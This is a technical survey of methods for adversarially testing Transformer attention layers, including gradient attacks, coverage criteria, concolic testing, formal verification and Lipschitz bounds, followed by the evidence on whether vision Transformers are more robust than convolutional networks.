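# Adversarial testing of Transformer attention: methods, evidence and limits

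## Attention layers and the methods used to test neural networks

Adversarial testing is a deliberate search for inputs on which a neural network fails. The tester starts with an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and looks for a change that makes the output wrong or at least different. The change must stay within a stated limit, called the perturbation budget, which might allow a change to one pixel value, one patch of the image or a few words. A changed input that causes a failure within this budget is called an adversarial example. Many experiments count label flips, where the predicted class changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. White-box testing uses the model's internals, while black-box testing uses only its inputs and outputs.

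Researchers designed most adversarial testing tools for networks without attention. Attention is the central operation of the Transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Most language models now use this architecture.

### Layers without attention

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs using learned weights, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A classifier has one output per class and labels an input with the class that has the largest output.

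A ReLU is either active or inactive, and each input determines the state of every ReLU in the network. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, call the full list of states an activation pattern and compare it to an execution path through a program. Within one pattern the network is a linear function of its input, which makes it easy to analyse, but the number of patterns can be very large. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that a naive analysis of n ReLUs may have to split into 2ⁿ cases. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 10⁹⁰ cases.

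A convolutional layer is a restricted form of feedforward layer. Each output depends on a small window of neighbouring positions, and the layer uses the same weights for every window, so if a shape moves across the image, the layer's response moves with it. Distant positions can influence each other only through a stack of such layers. In both feedforward and convolutional networks, training fixes the weights that combine the inputs, and they don't change from one example to the next.

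### One attention head, step by step

A Transformer processes a sequence of tokens, each a vector that represents a unit of input such as a word piece. The model adds position information to each vector because attention alone does not account for token order. An attention head then receives a matrix X with one token per row and computes its output in four steps.

1. The head multiplies X by three learned matrices to get Q = XW^Q, K = XW^K and V = XW^V. Each token now has a query, a key and a value, which are the corresponding rows of Q, K and V.
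2. For every pair of tokens i and j, the head takes the dot product of i's query with j's key and divides it by √d, where d is the length of a key. The result is the attention score sᵢⱼ, and the full table of scores is QKᵀ/√d.
3. Softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ). The weights in a row are positive and sum to one.
4. The output for token i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight aᵢⱼ.

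In one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Dividing by √d keeps the spread of the scores from growing with d. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. The original Transformer used d = 64, so unscaled dot products would have a standard deviation of 8, and dividing by 8 reduces this to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that larger scores would make softmax's gradients extremely small.

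In a sequence of two tokens, each token has a row of two attention weights. If the two scores behind a row are equal, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If the first score is larger by 5, the weights are about 0.993 and 0.007. Only the gap matters, so scores of 6 and 1 give the same weights as scores of 106 and 101. Suppose the first token's value is 10 and the second's is 20 (in a real model, these would be vectors). The output is 15 when the gap is 0 and about 10.07 when it is 5. If the second value increases to 30 and the scores stay the same, the output rises from 15 to 20 when the gap is 0, but only from about 10.07 to 10.13 when it is 5.

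The weights also become harder to change as the gap grows. Gradient-based searches depend on the slope of a weight a with respect to the gap, which is a(1 − a). This slope falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to about 0.0066 at a gap of 5, a factor of about 38.

Changing a token in a real model changes its value, query and key. The new query and key usually change the attention scores, and therefore the weights the head uses to combine the tokens' values. A convolutional layer's weights don't depend on its input, which is one reason the existing tools need changing.

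Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own three matrices. The original model had eight heads per layer, each producing vectors of length 64. The layer joins the eight results into a vector of length 512 and multiplies it by one more learned matrix, the output projection. A small feedforward network, with ReLU in the original design, then processes each token separately. The model adds the input of both the attention step and the feedforward network back to their respective outputs and rescales the result (layer normalization). A Transformer therefore contains many ordinary neurons, and a tool that examines only those will run on it but leave the attention weights unexamined.

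### Encoders, decoders and image patches

In a Transformer encoder, each token can attend to every token in the sequence, whereas in a decoder it can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The decoder sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before softmax, which makes their attention weights exactly zero.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, a study of test methods for language models, cover all three resulting designs:

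- Encoder-only models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, turn the whole input into an internal representation. With a task-specific layer on top they can serve as classifiers.
- Decoder-only models, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA, generate text one token at a time, each conditioned on the tokens so far.
- Encoder-decoder models, such as T5, join the two. In the layers that connect them, the decoder supplies the queries and the encoder supplies the keys and values.

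A Transformer's design affects which outputs a test can change and what counts as a failure. Changing the last word of a sentence can alter an encoder's output at every position, but it cannot alter a decoder's outputs at earlier positions. A tester can compare a classifier's single label before and after the change, but a text generator may return two different sentences that are both acceptable.

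Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image into square patches, map each patch to a vector and feed the sequence of vectors to a standard Transformer encoder, as if the patches were words. An image of H by W pixels with patches of P by P pixels gives HW/P² patch tokens, so a 32 by 32 image with 8 by 8 patches gives 16. The model adds an extra token to the front of the sequence and uses that token's final state to classify the image.

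This vision Transformer has far fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network. Every attention layer is global, and the model has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. Changing a single pixel directly alters one token, and the first attention layer can spread the effect to all the others. The feedforward parts use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so even they lack ReLU's clear division into active and inactive states.

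### Four families of testing tool

**Gradient attacks** deliver a failing input. They need white-box access and a loss L, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse for the correct label y. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters θ; an attack holds θ still and raises the loss by adjusting the input x. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a standard test, takes many:

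xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to move each input value to increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the same step size α. If a step takes the input outside the perturbation budget, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest permitted point. If the budget lets each pixel value change by at most ε, Π clips each value to within ε of its original value.

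The search can stall at a local peak of the loss, so testers repeat it from random starting points. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of several images of digits and everyday objects. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that other methods relying on gradients alone would do little better. They did not rule out isolated, much higher peaks. Their networks predate vision Transformers, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about searches that have to pass through softmax. When PGD finds no adversarial example, one may still exist.

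**Coverage-guided testing** delivers an adequacy score for a test suite, the set of inputs on which the tester runs the model. The idea comes from ordinary software, where engineers measure what share of a program's lines or branches their tests execute. That measure is nearly useless for a neural network, because almost any input runs all of the code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting neurons instead. For a test suite T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t, neuron coverage is

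NCov(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x. If a suite takes five neurons out of eight above the threshold, its coverage is 5/8, or 0.625. (The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" where this one has "for some", but in the experiments one input above the threshold is enough.)

Pei and colleagues compared code coverage with neuron coverage on fifteen networks, using ten randomly chosen inputs for each. The ten inputs always executed every line of the network's code. With the threshold at 0.75, they never covered more than 34% of the neurons, and on three large image classifiers they covered between 0.3% and 1.5%. Raising the threshold lowers neuron coverage, so a coverage figure means little unless the threshold is also reported.

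A tool can also use the score to generate tests. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes the usual loop. The tool mutates some seed inputs, uses the change in coverage to choose what to mutate next, and stops when it reaches a target score or runs out of computing budget. The loop assumes that higher coverage makes errors more likely to turn up, which is an empirical question. Coverage also doesn't show whether any output is wrong, so *DeepXplore* ran several models built for the same task and looked for inputs on which they disagreed. Later coverage criteria divide each neuron's range more finely or look at groups of neurons.

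**Concolic testing** uses a solver to compute test inputs that meet specified conditions. The name combines "concrete" and "symbolic". The tool runs the program on a concrete input and records a formula for each branch condition it reaches. It then keeps the conditions up to some point, negates the next one, and passes the result to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or shows that none exist. Any solution becomes the next input.

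Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x − 1), the starting input is x = 0.2, and x may change by at most 0.4 in either direction. At the starting input, 2x − 1 is −0.6, so the tool records the condition 2x − 1 < 0. Negating that condition and adding the limit on x gives 2x − 1 ≥ 0 with x between −0.2 and 0.6. A solver might return x = 0.55, which switches the neuron on. If x could change by only 0.1, the constraints would have no solution, and the tool would move on to another branch. Switching a neuron on may not change the label, so the tool has to run the network again on each new input.

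Sun and colleagues built the first concolic tester for neural networks, aimed at fully connected and convolutional layers, and used coverage goals to choose which formula to solve. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to small Transformer classifiers. Its tool searches directly for label flips. It then confirms each flip on the original model, because the solver works with an approximation of softmax.

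**Verification**, when it succeeds, proves that no input within the perturbation budget changes the output. *Reluplex*, an early verifier, extended a standard algorithm for linear constraints to handle ReLU. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. Many current verifiers compute bounds on neuron outputs. For the neuron above, if x lies between −0.2 and 0.6, then 2x − 1 lies between −1.4 and 0.2, and the output lies between 0 and 0.2. This proves, without testing any inputs, that the output stays below 0.3. In a deep network, such bounds loosen from layer to layer, and a verifier may have to split the problem into cases to tighten them.

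*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools from eleven teams. Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time scores zero. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds with case splitting. A deliberately minimal entry called SuperSimple first runs PGD to look for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with bounds alone. If neither attempt succeeds, it returns "unknown".

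## What stops existing test methods from carrying over unchanged

Each family of testing tools depends on a property of feedforward and convolutional networks that attention lacks. For example, a coverage tool needs a fixed list of units to count, but the number of attention weights in a Transformer varies with input length.

### The number of attention weights

The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and every head computes one attention weight for each ordered pair of tokens. An input of 128 tokens therefore produces

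128 × 128 × 12 × 12 = 2,359,296

attention weights, or about 2.4 million. The token vectors have 768 entries each, and a tester can read them at 13 points: after the embedding step and after each of the 12 layers. That makes 128 × 768 × 13 = 1,277,952 entries, about 1.28 million. Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, base a coverage measure for BERT on these two counts, but they print the second as about 0.1 million. This is an arithmetic slip: 128 × 768 is about 0.1 million before multiplying by 13.

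Doubling the input length doubles the number of vector entries and quadruples the number of attention weights. At 512 tokens, there are 5.1 million entries and 37.7 million weights. The entries outnumber the weights only for inputs of up to 69 tokens.

Some coverage criteria become impractical as the number of attention weights grows. One group compares every pair of neurons in a layer, and Ren and colleagues show that its memory use grows with the square of the layer's size. At 128 tokens, a single BERT layer has 196,608 attention weights, so a table of all pairs would have 38.7 billion entries and take up about 155 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

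Verifiers have a related problem, because each output of an attention layer depends on every token. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls this cross-position dependency. The paper presented the first verifier for Transformers. A verifier that traces each output's bounds back to the input has to carry terms for all n positions through every layer. Shi and colleagues reduced the computation by a factor of order n by replacing the backward pass inside attention layers with a forward one.

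### Softmax has no natural branches

Concolic testing works by negating branch conditions. Every ReLU neuron has one, but attention has almost none, because computing the scores takes only multiplication and addition, and softmax is a smooth function with a single formula.

The branches that a concolic tool does find come from how programmers implement softmax. The exponential of a large score can be too large for a computer to store, so standard code first subtracts the row's maximum from every score in the row. This leaves the weights unchanged because they depend only on the differences between scores. Finding the maximum requires a loop of comparisons, and Hong and colleagues report that this loop is the main source of branches in their attention code.

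Switching a ReLU moves the network to a different linear formula. Crossing a branch where a different attention score becomes the largest in its row is less significant, because the formula for the attention weights stays the same and the weights change smoothly through the tie. The branch records only which token has the largest weight in the row, so an input change can shift a lot of attention between tokens without crossing any such branch.

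Hong and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy model that has two tokens, 2 and 1. The tool replaces the first token with an unknown v. Leaving out a common factor of 1/√2, the scores are:

- first row: 3v² + 6v + 3 and 6v + 6
- second row: 6v + 6 and 12

At v = 2 the rows are (27, 18) and (18, 12), so the first score is the maximum in both. Reversing the order of the scores in the second row requires 12 > 6v + 6, or v < 1. The solver may return v = −3, which in this example changes the predicted class from 9 to 8.

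The tool cannot express an exponential to the solver, so it inserts the numerical value from the current run. The solver therefore treats the attention weights as constants. Its formulas show how v changes the token's value vector but not how v changes the weights, so a solution can fail when the tool tries it on the real model.

The concolic engine follows ordinary Python operations on single numbers, but most Transformer code calls a tensor library, which processes whole matrices at once. Hong and colleagues therefore had to rewrite attention with lists, loops and scalar arithmetic before the engine could track it.

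The lack of linear pieces also affects verification. With ReLU, a verifier can in principle reach a definite answer by checking every activation pattern, but smooth functions offer no such finite list of cases. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) considers networks that combine ReLU with smooth functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It proves that a general algorithm for verifying these networks exists if and only if there is an algorithm for deciding statements about real numbers that involve exponentials. Whether there is such a decision algorithm was an open problem at the time. The theorem does not mention softmax, but softmax is closely related to the sigmoid because, with two tokens, an attention weight is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores.

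### Attention multiplies one input-dependent quantity by another

In a feedforward layer, every multiplication is by a learned constant. In an attention score, both the query and the key depend on the input, which is why v² appears in the toy example. Reversing the first row there requires 6v + 6 > 3v² + 6v + 3, which simplifies to v² < 1. This is easy to solve with one unknown, but if the test may change several tokens, the constraints contain products of different unknowns, which the linear method behind *Reluplex* does not handle.

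The head then multiplies the attention weights by the values, and both depend on the input too. Shi and colleagues call this problem cross-nonlinearity, a term they also apply to the division inside softmax. They point out that an attention layer can't be written as a series of linear maps and functions of single numbers, the form that earlier verifiers assumed.

Products also loosen a verifier's bounds in the toy model. The first token has the query (v + 1, v + 1) and the key (2v + 2, v + 1), so its score, again without 1/√2, is 3(v + 1)². If v lies between −2 and 0, this score lies between 0 and 3. Suppose a verifier bounds the query and the key separately and then multiplies the ranges. The first product ranges from −2 to 2 and the second from −1 to 1, for a total of −3 to 3. The negative half of that range is impossible, because the two factors in each product always have the same sign,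 so neither product can be negative. The verifier then has to bound softmax over this wider range, which loosens the bounds further.

These products also slow verification. *Faith* (2022), which describes a faster verifier for graphics processors, profiled an existing Transformer verifier and found that dot products took around 45% of its running time. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes Transformer verification as still "at a very early stage" and attributes this to the model's many nonlinear parts, such as self-attention.

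### Text is discrete and varies in length

A pixel value can change by 0.01, but a word can only be replaced with another word. A gradient attack on text moves a word's vector to a new point that usually matches no word in the vocabulary. The tester can either search for real substitute words or allow changes to the vectors themselves. Shi and colleagues' verifier allows changes to the vectors and proves robustness within a small ball around a word's vector. If no other word's vector lies in that ball, the proof covers no word substitutions.

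Position is another difficulty. Patch 7 always covers the same region of a fixed-size image, but the third position in a text holds "this" in "I liked this aircraft" and "service" in "The customer service was exceptional". Adding one word at the start of a sentence shifts every later word, even if the meaning hardly changes. Sekhon and colleagues define a separate unit for each pair of positions in each head, so the unit for positions 3 and 5 combines unrelated word pairs from different sentences.

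Many of these units also go unused. Ren and colleagues use a question-pair dataset and a natural language inference dataset in which the average text has 20 to 22 words, while the limit is 128 tokens. A text of 20 tokens uses only 400 of the 16,384 position pairs in each head, or 2.4%. A suite of short texts therefore gets a low score on any coverage measure that counts all the pairs, no matter how varied its sentences are.

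Ren and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text, much as testers of convolutional networks average over positions in an image. They count the outputs of the attention and feedforward parts and leave out queries, keys and values. For BERT, this definition gives about 64,500 units regardless of text length. However, averaging can hide a strong local response. If a neuron outputs 10 on one token and 0 on the other 19, its average is 0.5, which falls below a threshold of 0.75. Averaging would not help with the attention weights themselves, because each row sums to one, so the average weight in a row of n tokens is always 1/n.

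Changing the length of a text gives a verifier a different problem, so a proof for a 20-token text does not cover the 21-token text that results from adding a word. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) defines attention with a version of softmax that takes a variable number of arguments, and describes work on verifying Transformers as sparse.

### How much a small change can alter the output

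Some robustness proofs rely on a limit to how fast a network's output can change. A function f has a Lipschitz constant K if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′, where K is the smallest number that works. Suppose the winning class leads by a margin m, and no class score can change by more than K per unit of input change. Then no change smaller than m/(2K) can alter the label.

For feedforward and convolutional networks, a valid K is easy to find. The constant for ReLU is 1, and the constant for a linear layer is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. The product of these constants is an upper limit for the whole network, so three layers that each stretch vectors by a factor of at most 2 give K ≤ 8. This limit is often far too high, but it holds for every input.

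Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large (their Theorem 3.1). The simplest version of their argument uses tokens that are single numbers, with the product xᵢxⱼ as the score and each token as its own value. Take the three tokens 0, t and −t. The first token's scores are all zero, so its attention weights are all 1/3 and its output is the average of the tokens, which is 0. Kim and colleagues' formula for the derivative of this output with respect to the first token is then 1/3 plus the variance of the three tokens:

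∂f₁/∂x₁ = 1/3 + 2t²/3

This is about 67 at t = 10 and about 6,667 at t = 100. Since t can be as large as we like, no fixed K is enough.

The 1/3 is the effect of the token's own value, and the rest comes from the change in the attention weights. At t = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 changes its scores to 0.0001, 1 and −1. The weights become about 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090, and the output rises from 0 to about 57.5. The output can't keep rising at that rate because it is a weighted average of the tokens, so it can't exceed 100.

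Limits do exist for restricted sets of inputs. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review of the subject, collect three of them for a single head. The one by Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, applies to n tokens whose vectors all have length at most R:

K ≤ √3 ‖W^V‖ · √( ‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n )

Here A combines the query and key matrices and includes the division by √d, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For large R, the bound grows roughly with R² and with √n, where n is the number of tokens. A looser bound by Hu and colleagues (2024) grows roughly with n². A later bound by Yudin and colleagues (2025) uses the actual attention weights and shrinks when nearly all the weight in each row is on one token.

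The scalar example allows a direct comparison. With t = 10, the true sensitivity at that input is about 67, and the three formulas give these values:

| Limit | Inputs it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | a small neighbourhood of one input | about 4,800 |
| Castin and colleagues | all inputs with three tokens between −10 and 10 | about 625 |
| Yudin and colleagues | the input itself | about 134 |

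Kim and colleagues' theorem matters less in practice because layer normalization keeps t from growing freely. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. With a scale of 1 and no shift, every normalized vector of 768 entries has length √768, about 27.7. Castin and colleagues point out that in standard designs the inputs to attention therefore stay within a region whose size depends only on the normalization parameters. In two pretrained versions of BERT, the average vector lengths were about 15.5 and 21.5.

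A limit therefore exists for a trained model, but it is so large that a proof based on it would cover only input changes far too small to matter. Castin and colleagues' measurements on BERT and GPT-2 imply that ‖A‖R² is at least on the order of 100. With that value, 128 tokens and ‖W^V‖ = 1, their formula gives about 3,900 for one head. Multiplying this across 12 layers gives about 10⁴³, before counting the rest of the network.

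Castin and colleagues also measured the sensitivity of individual attention layers on real text, using passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset. In BERT, sensitivity grew roughly with the fourth root of the length, so a layer was about twice as sensitive on a text 16 times as long. On token vectors designed to be difficult, it grew with the square root, as the formula allows. They had to build those vectors by hand because following the gradient of the sensitivity worked poorly. In pretrained GPT-2, sensitivity on real text could grow even faster than the square root, apparently because longer texts also had larger token vectors. A perturbation budget that is mild for a short text may therefore be more severe for a long one.

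### What fails outright and what changes meaning

When a test method fails outright on attention, the failure is usually easy to notice. A verifier that accepts only linear layers and ReLU can't represent an attention score, and a concolic engine has no branches to negate when the computation runs inside a tensor library. A robustness proof that multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants has no finite constant to use for attention unless the tester bounds the size of the token vectors.

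Whether coverage methods carry over is less clear. Sekhon and colleagues call earlier methods inapplicable to self-attention, but Ren and colleagues ran seven coverage criteria on Transformer language models. Ren's scores are valid for the outputs they counted, which don't include the attention weights.

Applying an old test criterion directly to attention weights gives a misleading score. Each row of weights sums to one, so at most one weight per row can exceed 0.5. With 128 tokens, a single input can therefore push at most 1 in 128 of a head's weights (0.8%) above that threshold. A low score may reflect this constraint more than any weakness in the test suite.

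Gradient attacks run unchanged on a vision Transformer because softmax is differentiable everywhere. But when an attack finds no adversarial example, the cause may be weak gradients through the attention weights rather than a robust model.

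## Choosing the inputs, the permitted change and the comparison model

A tester first chooses which inputs to start from, how much they may change, and which other model to compare the results with. These choices can determine the result, and researchers who made them differently have reached opposite conclusions about whether Transformers are harder to fool than convolutional networks.

### Perturbation budgets for images

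Most image tests limit the size of a change with a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of image classifiers, uses the common limits of 4/255 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 75 for L1, for colour values that run from 0 to 1.

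An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values. This is how three kinds of change measure up against those limits:

| Change | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 4/255 | 0.016 | 6.1 | 2,361 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1.7 | 3 |
| One 16 by 16 patch from black to white | 1 | 27.7 | 768 |
| Common limit | 0.016 | 2 | 75 |

The one-pixel change is about 64 times the L∞ limit but falls within the other two limits. A proof of robustness up to an L2 norm of 2 therefore covers every possible change to a single pixel, while a proof for the L∞ limit covers only faint ones. The patch exceeds all three limits, so testers limit patches by area and let the pixel values inside them vary freely.

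Small changes to every pixel alter all of a vision Transformer's tokens at once. A failure shows that someone who controls the image file can fool the model with a change that people barely notice, but it doesn't show which token was responsible. A one-pixel change, the limit used in the constraint-solver experiments described later, enters through a single token, which makes a failure easier to trace. However, surviving a one-pixel attack is little evidence that a model is robust. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), six image models had accuracies of 71% to 77% under a one-pixel attack and less than 9% under one setting of PGD.

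A patch resembles a sticker on a real object, and some attacks use patches to draw the model's attention towards them. The patch's position affects how many tokens it changes. A 16 by 16 pixel patch changes one token if it lines up with a square in the model's 16 by 16 pixel grid, but four if it is off by half a square in both directions.

Results for one budget may not hold for another, and even the ranking of two models can reverse. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They used adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated during training. After training against L∞ changes only, a convolutional network called WideResNet kept 44.1% accuracy under L∞ attack but only 8.0% under L1 attack. A vision Transformer, ViT-B, kept 31.0% under L∞ attack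 and 32.6% under L1 attack.

A model that is robust within a budget also doesn't necessarily categorize images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two predicted classes. On images designed to make a given model disagree with another, that model matched individual people's choices about half the time, which is chance level. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice about 86% of the time.

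### Text edits and whether the meaning survives

A text budget usually limits the number of edits. If each of the 20 words in a sentence has ten acceptable substitutes, a budget of two words allows 19,200 altered sentences. A tester can run all of them, and if none changes the predicted label, no attack on that sentence can succeed with those substitutes and that budget. A budget of five words allows more than 1.5 billion, so the tester has to search selectively.

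Making sure that the right answer hasn't changed is harder. For example, changing one letter turns "the film is not good" into "the film is now good", so a sentiment classifier should change its label.

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, a character-level attack. It estimates which words matter most to the prediction, then swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts letters in them. A cap on edit distance, the number of single-character changes between two strings, keeps the text recognisable. The method relies on readers still understanding a misspelled word that the model receives as an unfamiliar token or a different series of word pieces. A failure shows that the model is sensitive to spelling, which matters for a spam filter but is little evidence of how the model handles synonyms.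 The cap doesn't ensure that the meaning stays the same, as the "not" and "now" example shows.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, a tool that replaces whole words. It ranks words by how much the model's confidence drops when it removes each one. For the top-ranked words, it looks for substitutes with similar word vectors and the same part of speech. It then uses a separate sentence-encoding model to compare the old and new sentences, and rejects the change if their similarity is below a threshold. Jin and colleagues also asked people to judge samples of the output.

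These automatic checks can be too lenient. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris and colleagues examined two word-substitution attacks, including TextFooler. The changes often failed to preserve meaning, and 38% introduced grammatical errors. Raising the similarity thresholds to levels that human judgments supported cut the attack success rate by more than 70 percentage points, so most of the model's apparent failures had depended on the looser thresholds.

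CheckList, from *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) by Ribeiro and colleagues, puts the human judgment at the start, when the tester chooses a type of edit that shouldn't affect the answer. One of its invariance tests replaces one city with another in a tweet about an airline and checks whether the predicted sentiment stays the same. This needs no correct labels, but the edit has to suit the task. The same replacement could change the correct answer to a question about where a flight landed.

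### Label flips and wrong answers

A model fails an invariance test when its predicted label changes, whether or not the change introduces a new error. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, instead count a changed input as adversarial only if the model's prediction differs from the true label. The two definitions agree when the model classifies the original input correctly, but they can differ when it already misclassifies that input.

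In an invented example, a model labels 80 of 100 images correctly. An attack changes the model's labels for 20 of those 80 and for 12 of the 20 it already had wrong. Of those 12, 5 become correct.

- The flip rate is 32 out of 100, or 32%.
- The attack success rate on images the model first got right is 20 out of 80, or 25%.
- The robust accuracy, the share of images that the model gets right both before and after the attack, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The corresponding error rate is 40%.

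The choice of measure can also change which model appears more robust. If a second model labels 60 of 100 inputs correctly before the attack and the attack flips 12 of those labels, its attack success rate is 20%, which is better than the first model's 25%. But its robust accuracy is 48%, which is worse than the first model's 60%.

Some testers avoid the problem by discarding misclassified inputs. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) used 1,000 images that every model in the study classified correctly, so any change in a model's prediction was an error. But such images are easier than average, and adding one weak model to the study changes which images qualify.

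### The early claim that Transformers are more robust

Some early studies, including one by Aldahdooh and colleagues, concluded that vision Transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks. The standard vision Transformers in the Aldahdooh study had 49 to 304 million parameters and were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Its convolutional networks were trained only on ImageNet-1k, the smaller and more usual benchmark with 1,000 object classes, and two of the three had about 25 million parameters or fewer. The comparison therefore did not separate the effect of attention from those of model size and training data.

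In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared DeiT-S, a vision Transformer with about 22 million parameters, with ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million. They trained both models on ImageNet-1k for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and the two reached nearly the same accuracy on unaltered images, 76.8% and 76.9%.

The main attack was AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD with two other methods, one of them black-box. With an L∞ limit of 0.001, accuracy was 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50. That limit is about a quarter of the step between neighbouring values in an 8-bit image, so saving the altered image in that format could erase the change. With a limit of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0% for both models.

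Bai and colleagues then trained both models adversarially:

| Model | Activation function | Accuracy under 100-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 40.3% | 35.5% |

The Transformer's lead of nine points under AutoAttack disappeared when ResNet-50 used the same smooth activation function. Attention was not needed to explain it.

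However, the training recipes never matched completely. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with AdamW, the optimizer used for DeiT-S, and became unstable with the Transformer's strong data augmentation (random alterations to the training images). DeiT-S needed that augmentation phased in over the first ten epochs. When DeiT-S was trained with ResNet-50's recipe instead, its accuracy under PGD dropped to 31.9%, about the same as the ReLU version of ResNet-50. The experiment shows that a convolutional network can match the Transformer's robustness, but it doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

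Patch attacks gave a similar result. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S had 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 19.7% when up to four textured patches covered at most 10% of the image. DeiT-S's training included CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and so resembles a patch attack. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix alone raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and adding RandAugment, which applies random distortions, raised it to 52.4%.

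Bai and colleagues did find an advantage for the Transformer on shifted data, meaning images that differ from the training set without any attacker choosing the difference. They tried several recipes for ResNet-50 and compared the best one with DeiT-S:

| Test set | ResNet-50, standard recipe | ResNet-50, best recipe | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, difficult natural photographs (accuracy) | 3.2% | 6.3% | 12.2% |
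| Stylized-ImageNet, images with altered textures (accuracy) | 8.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| ImageNet-C, noise, blur and similar damage (error score, lower is better) | 57.9 | 52.3 | 48.0 |

Training ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S didn't close the gap either, and Bai and colleagues credited the Transformer's architecture. But ResNet-50 is an old design, and *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows features such as image patches from Transformers. Among models trained only on ImageNet-1k, the largest ConvNeXt averaged 51.0% across ten test sets, seven of them with shifted data, and the best Transformer averaged 47.1%. With pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the best model of each kind averaged 57.4%. The advantage that Bai and colleagues found over ResNet-50 therefore doesn't extend to convolutional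 networks in general.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

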